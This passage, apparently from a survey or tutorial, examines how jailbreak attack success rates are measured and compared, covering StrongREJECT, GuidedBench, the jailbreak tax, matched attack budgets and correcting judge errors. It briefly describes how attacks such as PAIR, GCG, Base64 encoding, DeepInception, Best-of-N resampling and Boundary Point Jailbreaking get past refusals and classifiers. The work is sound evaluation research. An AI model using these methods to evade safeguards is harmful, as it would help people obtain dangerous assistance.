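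An attack's score also needs to be compared with the model's score without a jailbreak. In an example from the StrongREJECT documentation, GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 0.17 on a small version of the list with no jailbreak, so an attack that scored 0.2 against that model would have added almost nothing.

### Agreement with human raters

To test the judge, Bowen and colleagues had five workers from the data-labelling company Labelbox rate the harmfulness of 1,361 answers from 17 jailbreaks. The team took the median rating for each answer and converted it to a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, StrongREJECT's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.580 for a string search.

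HarmBench's classifier can only give 0 or 1, but its average error was almost as low, at 0.090. Most of the answers were therefore probably either plainly harmful or plainly useless, and the two benchmarks' criteria would seldom lead to different verdicts on those.

The string search did worst at ranking the attacks. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, so it tended to place weaker attacks above stronger ones. StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85.

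### The loss of ability under a jailbreak

Bowen and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Many jailbreaks with reported success rates near 100% scored below 0.2. PAIR and PAP were the most effective, and the best of the others averaged 0.37 against GPT-4o.

These figures alone don't show that the original papers were wrong, because an average score isn't a success rate and some of the papers tested older models that may have been easier to jailbreak. A low average can also come from refusals, poor answers or both.

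Two further experiments measured the decline in answer quality separately from refusals. In the first, the team ran the 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any drop in its score had to come from a loss of ability. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge whose harmless questions GPT-4o answers willingly. GPT-4o got 75% right without a jailbreak. Nearly every jailbreak lowered this score, and every version of an attack based on Base64, a standard text encoding, took it below 15%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so many of the replies to the Base64 attacks probably contained no usable answer.

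In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to damage the answers most. This would explain why the string search ranked jailbreaks backward, since it checks only for refusals and ignores the quality of the answers. PAIR and PAP are exceptions, because they got the highest scores on the benchmark and couldn't have done so if they had ruined the answers. The 37 methods also include several versions of the same encoding, so the trend is based on fewer than 37 distinct attacks.

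StrongREJECT's judge still has to guess whether a harmful answer is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example in mathematics and biology. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers on five test sets. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

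$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy without refusal training} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy without refusal training}}$$

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when jailbroken. If a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right and gets 60 right when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. In models trained to refuse math questions, all the jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

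*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results as showing a tax that ranged from almost nothing, for jailbreaks that give the model many examples, to over 90% for PAIR and TAP. The figure for PAIR is surprising after its success on StrongREJECT. It is probably so high because PAIR rewrites the request. A reworded request for general advice can still get the advice, but a mathematics problem with one number changed has a different answer. If so, the tax measured on mathematics overstates how much PAIR reduces the usefulness of answers to requests that need less precision.

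Nikolić and colleagues tested models including versions of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the measurement with newer Claude models, 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. The stronger models were better at decoding disguised requests, which seems to explain much of the difference.

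The most worrying result comes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated black-box attack on the classifiers that screen a model's conversations. It got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model, and Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its accuracy under the attack. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it can be released.

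Their evidence covers one family of models and harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the current classifiers. The tax also remains larger for harder work, averaging 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training working as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40%. But the 2024 finding that most jailbreaks yield poor answers is clearly less reassuring for a strong model than it was for GPT-4o.

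### GuidedBench: a checklist for each request

StrongREJECT uses the same rubric for every request, so the judge has to work out what a useful answer would contain. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges go wrong at this step. It reviewed 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022, all highly cited or from leading conferences. Keyword search was the most common way of judging and, it found, the most error-prone. Many other studies used a language model with general instructions as the judge. Without criteria for the particular request, these judges tended to give extreme scores, so a graded scale worked much like a yes/no rule.

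Huang and colleagues presented GuidedBench at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They built it from six older lists, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, reducing 1,823 requests to 200 and rewording most of them. The main set of 180 covers topics on which all the target models refuse without an attack. The other 20 cover topics on which developers' policies differ, such as financial advice.

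They removed requests whose answers would be just as useful for an innocent purpose. They also excluded requests set in an invented scenario, because they regard the scenario as a kind of jailbreak. By that standard, GPT-4 often complies with HarmBench's contextual requests partly because the context acts as an attack.

Each of the 200 requests has its own checklist. The items are either entities, meaning specific things that the answer must name, or actions, meaning steps that it must explain. A checklist has at most three of each and averages 4.3 items in total. Six specialists in language-model safety reviewed the checklists. For the paper boat, a checklist might have four items:

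- The answer specifies a rectangular sheet.
- It explains folding the top corners to the middle.
- It explains turning up the flaps at the bottom.
- It explains pulling the resulting hat open and flattening it.

The judge only has to decide whether each item is present. The vague answer above would score 0 out of 4, and an answer that left out only the last step would score 75%. The twelve exact but wrong folds would lose their credit too, unless some of them happened to match the list. If the answer to request $i$ contains $k_i$ of the $m_i$ items on its checklist, the attack success rate over $n$ requests is

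$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{k_i}{m_i}$$

This differs from the usual meaning of a success rate. An attack that gets complete answers to 30% of requests has an ASR of 30%, and so does one that gets 30% of the items for every request. The first is probably much more dangerous, since three steps out of ten may be useless. Huang and colleagues considered giving more weight to riskier items, but decided that would be too subjective. They also considered giving more weight to items that matter only in combination, but decided that wouldn't suit every request.

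Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some attacks had reported success rates above 90% on older benchmarks, but the best reached only about 30% on GuidedBench. They attribute the lower figures to correcting earlier misjudgments. Some of the difference must also come from the new requests and from a change in what the score measures.

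Answer length may also matter, because GuidedBench judges only the first 512 tokens, as HarmBench does. That is often enough for a yes/no judge to tell that a model is complying, but the last steps of a long set of instructions may come after the cutoff and receive no credit.

The checklists also made judges agree more. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao 1.5 Pro score the same answers. They avoided stricter models because these often refuse to read harmful text, even as judges. The variance between the three judges was at least 76.03% lower than with the other scoring systems. Because variance is a squared quantity, this means the typical gap between their scores roughly halved. The drop may partly reflect lower scores, since judges have less room to disagree when most answers score close to zero. The judges can also agree on a wrong score, because all three will miss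 a dangerous alternative method if the checklist omits it.

### Willingness, ability and harm

HarmBench counts attempts to separate a model's willingness to comply from its ability. This matters most when a developer replaces a weak model with a strong one and trains it to refuse in the same way. If the weak model scored low because it was incompetent, the new model could be dangerous even though the safeguards haven't changed. A test that counts attempts would have exposed the problem earlier.

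*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (FAR.AI, 2025) defines a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as its accuracy on dangerous questions multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. A small model that complies with 90% of requests and is right 20% of the time would score 18%, while a large one that complies with 30% and is right 90% of the time would score 27%. The small model has the worse safeguard, but the large one gives out more dangerous information. Reporting only the compliance rate or only the product would hide one of these facts. In FAR.AI's tests of Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, this score grew with model size once the safeguards were removed.

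The argument for counting usefulness is that jailbreaks matter because of the harm they can cause. An empty answer to a dangerous question mostly just embarrasses the developer. Researchers who count it as a success can waste effort defending against attacks that give attackers nothing, and pay less attention to more effective ones.

Even a correct and complete answer may add little if the attacker could have found it elsewhere. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks. It first rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the gain is zero, the rating stops there and the finding is "informational". Otherwise the rating also depends on how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily attackers could find the technique.

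Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same output would rate as zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is poor for comparing models over time because a rating can fall even when the model has not changed.

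Whether a model attempts to answer is therefore the better measure for comparing safeguards, while the usefulness of its answer is better for estimating the danger from a particular attack. A benchmark can report both with little extra work. StrongREJECT's judge already records refusal separately from quality, and the distinction is lost only when the formula combines them.

### What developers count in 2026

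Developers' system cards, the safety reports published with new models, use both criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes one jailbreak test of each kind. The first uses a fixed set of attacks and measures how often the model refused to give unsafe help. In the second, attackers adapt over several messages, and the score depends on whether the answers could "meaningfully facilitate" harmful requests. This criterion is close to StrongREJECT's, although the card doesn't describe a rubric for deciding what is meaningful. OpenAI ran both tests without the additional filters that protect the public product.

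StrongREJECT itself no longer seems to appear in these reports. OpenAI once used it as one of two jailbreak tests, according to an unofficial copy of the company's evaluations page, but the jailbreak section of the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't mention it.

Refusal is the more common measure in the other developers' reports. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes adding jailbreaks to harmful requests and having another model grade whether Grok "correctly" refused. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a "violation rate" of 0.01 to 0.02 for jailbreaks in the user's message. If xAI still grades the same way, this rate counts failures to refuse, regardless of the answer's quality. The same card gives a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, so the low rate in chat is weak evidence of how the model will behave as an agent.

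In its September 2026 card, Anthropic likewise reports how often Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic counts "failed and borderline responses" in conversations about elections, which allows for answers between refusal and full compliance.

OpenAI's multi-turn test also counts more strictly than the others. With a budget of $n$ attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the reported figure is one minus the any-of-K success rate. This magnifies the effect of the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, and the errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 100 harmless answers about 63% of the time, so a perfectly safe model would usually fail at that budget. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) acknowledges that at high budgets the judge has to be as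 robust as the model. The new model did worse on this test than its predecessor, and OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive".

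## GCG against Generation Exploitation: when two success rates can be compared

A model that faces more attacks in OpenAI's multi-turn test is more likely to fail it, even if no single attack is stronger. The same effect can make one attack look better than another. The 2023 paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported that the attack succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the experiment and found that the two percentages measure different things.

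### One response against 392

Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings. The original experiments used 49 settings and sampled eight responses at each, for 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a separate classifier judged it. For GCG, the same experiments ran 500 search steps on each request, took the string from the last step and sampled a single response.

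Let $Y$ be a request drawn at random from the kind under study, with $f$ for the target model and $c$ for the judge as in HarmBench's formula. The GCG figure then estimates

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{GCG}} = \Pr\big[\,c(f(Y+s_{500};\phi_0),\,Y) = 1\,\big]$$

where $s_{500}$ is the string after 500 steps and $\phi_0$ is one fixed group of settings. The Generation Exploitation figure estimates

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{GE}} = \Pr\Big[\,\max_{\phi \in \Phi}\ \max_{1 \le k \le 8} c(f_k(Y;\phi),\,Y) = 1\,\Big]$$

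where $\Phi$ contains the 49 settings and $f_k$ is the $k$-th response at a setting. The maximum of a list of zeros and ones is 1 if the list contains a single 1, so this is an any-of-392 rate, while the GCG figure is a one-shot rate. (The formula simplifies slightly by letting the judge choose the best response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model instead lowers the rate only modestly.)

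Suppose a request has a 1% chance of success each time someone sends it. The chance that 392 independent tries all fail is $0.99^{392}$, or about 2%, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

A model that refuses this request 99 times in 100 would therefore almost always count as jailbroken under the second rule and almost never under the first. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would have been fairer to judge GCG on 392 tries too, using strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

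However, the comparison probably favoured GCG by allowing it much more computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the arithmetic operations that attacks need. Each step of its version of GCG tests 128 candidate strings and calculates which changes look promising. At the paper's reported text lengths, one step takes about as much computation as 50 ordinary responses, so 500 steps would take about as much as 25,000. The 2023 experiment may have used a different number of candidates, but Generation Exploitation almost certainly needed much less computation. It may well be the better choice for someone with little computing power, but the 89% and 31% success rates don't establish that because neither takes computation into account.

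### Many tries at one setting

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the choice of settings mattered. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of the original 49 settings and at two higher temperatures. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings made token choice more random.

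The one-shot rate is an average over requests, so it can stay the same while the chances for individual requests change a lot. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the one-shot rate and the any-of-49 rate are both 20%, because repetition can't help when the chance is zero. If a higher temperature makes the first 20 requests succeed 84% of the time and the other 80 succeed 4% of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is about 89%.

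In the experiment, raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Most of Generation Exploitation's advantage on this model therefore seems to come from combining random settings with many tries, with little added by the search for an especially weak setting. The evidence is less clear for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, whose one-shot success rate rose more with temperature.

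If repetition is this effective, an attack that gets many tries should have to beat plain repetition. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models using 160 questions. It allowed attacks that revise their own prompts up to 50 revisions per question, but its baseline without an attack was a single response to the unchanged question. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time, and the best attack, LAA, which improves a hand-written template by random search, succeeded 88%.

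Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 questions, unmodified, to the same model and sampled 50 responses to each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success. Most of the other attacks had scored below 60%, so on these figures they did worse than repeatedly sampling responses to the original questions.

The 83% is probably too high. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper as their judge, while Chu and colleagues used a different one. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers per request, that classifier found at least one success for 80% of the requests, but one author's informal reading of the responses put the figure at about 42%. This suggests that the classifier accepts a lot of incoherent text. A temperature of 2.0 produces more such text than the 0.8 that Nguyen and colleagues used.

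JailbreakRadar already contained a cleaner comparison. It included Generation Exploitation among its 17 attacks and gave it 50 settings with one response at each, which is close to plain resampling. With the same questions and judge as LAA, Generation Exploitation succeeded 72% of the time on Llama 2. LAA's lead over repetition was therefore about 16 points, rather than the 57 obtained by comparing it with the single-response baseline or the five obtained by comparing it with the 83%. Generation Exploitation still beat the other 15 attacks on this model, including GCG at 56%.

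### Conceptual coherence and measurement validity

Chouldechova and colleagues use cases like these to argue for a general test of when two ASRs can be compared. They start by distinguishing a result from the conclusion people draw from it. If one attack succeeds on 65% of a list of requests and another on 40%, the first has the higher ASR on that list. A researcher who says the first attack is better is also making a claim about requests that aren't on the list and responses the model hasn't yet given. For that claim, the ASR matters only as an estimate of a probability that holds beyond the experiment.

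To say which probability a success rate estimates, a researcher has to specify what counts as a harmful response, the population of requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access, the model's settings and the number of tries.

A comparison can then fail in two ways. The first is that it lacks conceptual coherence, meaning that the difference between the two probabilities doesn't bear on the claim. The comparison between Generation Exploitation and GCG fails in this way. Even with a perfect judge and a perfect sample of requests, Generation Exploitation's rate would count a success if any of 392 attempts worked, while GCG's would count only a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to ranking two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

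Even if the probabilities are comparable, the ASRs may be poor estimates of them, and the comparison then lacks measurement validity. The list may contain the wrong kind of request, or the judge may make more mistakes on one model or attack than on another. A larger sample reduces random error but fixes neither problem.

They conclude that the comparison is meaningful when both conditions hold. The first condition depends on the claim being made, so there is some room for disagreement. A defender of Generation Exploitation could argue that attackers can try 392 times and care only whether any attempt succeeds. This is a good reason to report any-of-392 rates, but then GCG should get 392 attempts too.

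Using the same procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new model on data that includes the benchmark, the same test measures something different on that model than it did on the old one. A valid comparison also doesn't always require identical procedures. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, but it can apply the same definition of toxic speech to both.

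Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. Much red teaming only looks for examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of. One convincing example proves that the fault exists, and a tester can report it to the developer without knowing how often it occurs.

### Questions that break no policy

JailbreakRadar shows how a list of questions can make an attack success rate (ASR) invalid. Chu and colleagues merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories of violation. They collected ten questions for each category, taking some from older lists and generating others with a language model. Two people then checked that each question fit its category.

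The models' responses suggest that this check didn't work well for every category. The table gives the average ASR (%) across the tested models for six of the 16 categories.

| Category | No attack | Average of the 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 3 | 42 |
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6 | 40 |
| Malicious software | 15 | 47 |
| Adult content | 83 | 64 |
| Political activities | 86 | 70 |
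| AI usage disclosure | 94 | 67 |

Attacks help a great deal in the first three categories, where models usually refuse the plain question. In the last three, models usually answer the plain question, and the average attack makes success less likely. The same is true of impersonation, unauthorised practice and well-being infringement. The six categories where the average attack makes success less likely account for about three quarters of the successes without an attack.

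Chu and colleagues suggest that these topics seem less harmful, so the people who rated answers for safety training may have paid less attention to them. Developers may also have decided that refusing would make their models less useful.

Chouldechova and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that many of the questions aren't harmful. They compared the ten political questions with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time, and judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven might, and answering two clearly wouldn't. Several questions ask whether the model can do something the policy forbids, but don't give it enough information to do it. One asks for help with a large number of social media posts for a campaign without naming the candidate or the issues, and Llama 3 replied by asking for details.

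These verdicts are also judgments, and a stricter reader might classify some of the seven borderline cases differently. Chu and colleagues found that political requests had the highest ASR on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly bans them. Despite the uncertainty in the verdicts, that finding is weak evidence that the ban failed.

The easy questions also affect comparisons between attacks. An attack that disguises its questions may fail on some that the model would have answered anyway, because the model misreads or refuses the disguised version. Plain resampling doesn't have this disadvantage, which is another reason to distrust the 83%. The comparison would be fairer if questions that the target model answers when asked directly were left out, or at least reported separately.

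Another problem with comparing categories is that nobody has matched the difficulty of their questions. A model might face blatant requests in one category and subtle ones in another, so a higher ASR in the second wouldn't show that its training on that topic is worse. Chouldechova and colleagues think the comparison would make sense if each category's requests were a sample of what real users ask. The rates would then describe how often the model misbehaves on each topic in practice.

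### Matching the budgets

The most direct way to correct for unequal budgets is to give every attack the same number of tries, which can reverse a ranking. In one test on Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, one response per request, and it succeeded 32% of the time. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request got up to 25 responses and succeeded 64% of the time. When both attacks were allowed five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole drop.

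Five tries is as arbitrary as 25, so it is better to plot success against the number of tries. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for attacks that used up to 100 calls to the target model per request. One of them, Best-of-N, makes random changes to a request's text and tries again. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its success rate after five calls was 43.5%, against 60.5% for TAP. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, so a paper could accurately report either attack as stronger, depending on the number of calls it allowed.

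He and colleagues count calls to the target model because every black-box attack needs them, anyone can count them, and providers limit them. An attacker who sends hundreds of suspicious messages may also lose the account. He and colleagues report calls to the attacker's own model separately, because calls to the target alone don't measure everything an attack uses. In their tests, ReNeLLM averaged only 3.9 calls to the target per request, but it first made many calls to the attacker's model to rewrite the request.

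Ehghaghi and colleagues object to counting calls alone because one call can require far more computation than another, so they plot success against arithmetic operations. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, reaching a 50% success rate took an average of about 400 trillion operations per request for GCG, 39 trillion for PAIR and 23 trillion for an attack that applies ready-made templates.

This measure can mislead too. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as on the half-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes about 14 times as much computation. Most of the increase therefore comes from the model's size rather than its resistance to the attack. The attacker needs the extra computation either way, but a developer who wants to know whether the safeguards improved should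 also look at the number of steps.

The number of calls is the better measure for a commercial service that monitors its users, and the amount of computation is better for a model that attackers can run on their own machines. A third possible measure is money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out the method behind FAR.AI's price estimates, combines the price of a query, the share of candidate jailbreaks that work, and the cost of confirming that one works reliably. An attacker who drops weak candidates after a quick test pays less than one who tests every candidate in full, so the paper gives a separate price for each.

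*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and the number of calls into one measure by giving each success a score between 0.8 and 1, which falls as the attack uses more calls. An attack that always succeeds but uses its whole budget would score 0.8, and so would one that succeeds on the first call for 80% of requests and never for the rest. A curve of success rate against number of calls would show the difference between these two attacks, without requiring a choice of how heavily to penalise each call.

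Long curves are expensive to measure, but Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a way to extend short ones. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $\mathrm{ASR@}n$ is the any-of-$n$ rate, then for a larger number of tries $N$

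$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ depends on how many requests have a near-zero chance of success on each try. When there are many, $a$ is small and the success rate rises slowly with more tries. With $a = 0.4$ and a success rate of 60% after 100 tries, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000. In experiments, forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 tries, based on data from 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

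The formula assumes that tries are independent, which isn't true of attacks like PAIR that use earlier answers to revise their prompts. It also predicts how often the judge will score a try as a success, so the predicted rate includes the judge's false positives.

An attack's budget can also include unreported trials of different settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on Mistral 7B with three templates and one to three rounds of rewriting. The best of the nine combinations succeeded on 69% of 100 HarmBench requests, and the average combination on 39.7%. Counting a request as a success if any of the three templates worked within three rounds raised the rate to 88%. All three figures are legitimate, but reporting only the first makes PAIR look more dependable than it is and understates how many requests it can succeed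 on.

Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates work on different requests. This may be true, but they didn't compare their result with a resampling baseline. With one round each, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one worked on 48%. If every request were equally hard, three independent tries at those rates would be expected to succeed at least once on 49% of requests. Running the best template three times would have shown how much of the gain came from using different templates and how much from extra tries.

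Papers also use the names of these counting rules inconsistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" means success by any attempt on a request in some papers and the score of the single best template across all requests in others. They also found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and omit its calculation from their published code. Readers need the verdict on every response to recalculate a rate under another rule, so publishing those verdicts would help more than agreeing on a name.

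Nguyen and colleagues recommend two baseline tests of the unchanged requests, one with a single response and one with the same settings and number of responses as the attack. The difference between the baselines shows the effect of repetition, and any further increase under the attack shows what the attack adds. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N, which is harder to beat, as the baseline for a stronger test.

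### Security Cube and the other qualities of an attack

Even a fair success rate describes only one quality of an attack. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaks and found that 20 evaluated attacks by ASR alone. Their own framework, Security Cube, also measures an attack's cost, its consistency, how well it transfers between models, and how much it changes a model's internal state. They tested 13 attacks on ten models. The table shows some of the results for five of the attacks, with costs in tokens on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

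| Attack | Average ASR (%) | Concentration | Instability | Tokens per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 5,682 |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 81,789 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 444,005 |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 889 |
| Best-of-N | 18.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 28,781 |

The concentration index measures whether an attack's success comes from a few models or from all of them. If $\alpha_i$ is the ASR on model $i$, the index is

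$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\right)^2$$

With ten models, this measure is 0.1 for an attack that works equally well on all of them and 1 for an attack that works on only one. ActorBreaker and LLM-Adaptive have similar average ASRs, but either average could easily mislead a developer because the two attacks' success rates vary so differently across models. ActorBreaker, which spreads its request over a conversation, succeeded between 25% and 79.5% of the time on every model. LLM-Adaptive, which JailbreakRadar calls LAA, succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini.

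Attacks with similar ASRs can have very different token counts in the cost column. CodeAttacker, which hides a request in a programming task, had nearly the same average ASR as LLM-Adaptive but used about one five-hundredth of the tokens.

Best-of-N succeeded 11% of the time on Llama 3 8B Instruct in Security Cube, but 96% of the time on the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the study by He and colleagues, which allowed up to 100 calls. Because the studies used different models and judges, we can't tell from these percentages how much of the gap comes from the number of tries.

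Xu and colleagues measured instability by generating ten prompts for each of 12 questions and reporting the standard deviation of the results. For yes-or-no results with a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the instability score adds no information beyond the success rate. The score is 0 for an attack that always works or never works, and it peaks at 0.5 for one that works half the time.

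ReNeLLM's score of 0.44, the worst of the 13, therefore means that it sometimes worked and sometimes failed on each question. Xu and colleagues treat this as a weakness, which it is for an attacker with a single try, but a moderate chance on every request is close to ideal for one who can try again. In He and colleagues' tests on five other models, ReNeLLM succeeded on an average of 98.7% of requests within 100 calls.

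## Automated judges checked against human labels

Most success rates in jailbreak research come from an automated judge's verdicts, because benchmarks produce too many responses for people to read. A leakage test can compare a response with the hidden text, but a jailbreak test has no such reference, so the judge has to interpret the response and sometimes gets it wrong. These mistakes can make a reported rate too high or too low, and can give two equally safe models different scores. To correct for them, researchers first need people to label some of the same responses.

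### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, the share of responses that really are harmful. The judge flags a share of these equal to its recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), and a share of the harmless responses equal to its false positive rate (FPR). If each request gets one response, the ASR to expect is the sum of the two groups:

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

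Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two models that each give a harmful response half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each model, yet the expected ASR is 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second:

$$0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46 \qquad 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

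The second model looks 14 points less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. The judge's accuracy is 80% on both models, so reporting it wouldn't reveal the problem.

The direction of the error depends on the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that false positives and missed successes cancel out when

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FPR} + (1 - \mathrm{TPR})}$$

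The reported success rate is too high when the true rate is below this point and too low when it is above. With the judge's error rates on the second model, the point is 75%. Attacks on well-defended models rarely succeed that often, so a judge like this will usually report too high a rate for them.

Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which an attack had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge. The same study found that both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, an error they seldom made on other models.

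The choice of judge can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Across three models combined, it succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a string search, 62.7% according to the classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper, and 2.7% according to a judge model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The attack ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers from Vicuna 7B and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

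The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, the attack that wraps requests in fiction, while the StrongREJECT-style judge found a 37.3% success rate. The classifier was therefore not consistently more lenient than the other judge, and no single adjustment for strictness could make the two agree.

### Working back to the true rate

Solving the formula for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

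Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the two models above, it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, both of which equal 50%.

The correction assumes that the judge does better than guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) expresses as a TPR higher than the FPR. The correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close. An error of one point in the reported ASR becomes an error of 1.7 points in the corrected ASR if the rates differ by 0.6, and ten points if they differ by 0.1.

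The TPR and FPR are estimates too, because they come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from the second model. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected rate of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 59%, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of other responses. They suggest labelling a few responses of each kind first, then concentrating on the kind that adds more uncertainty. When the true rate is low, the harmless responses usually add more, because the estimate then depends mostly on the FPR.

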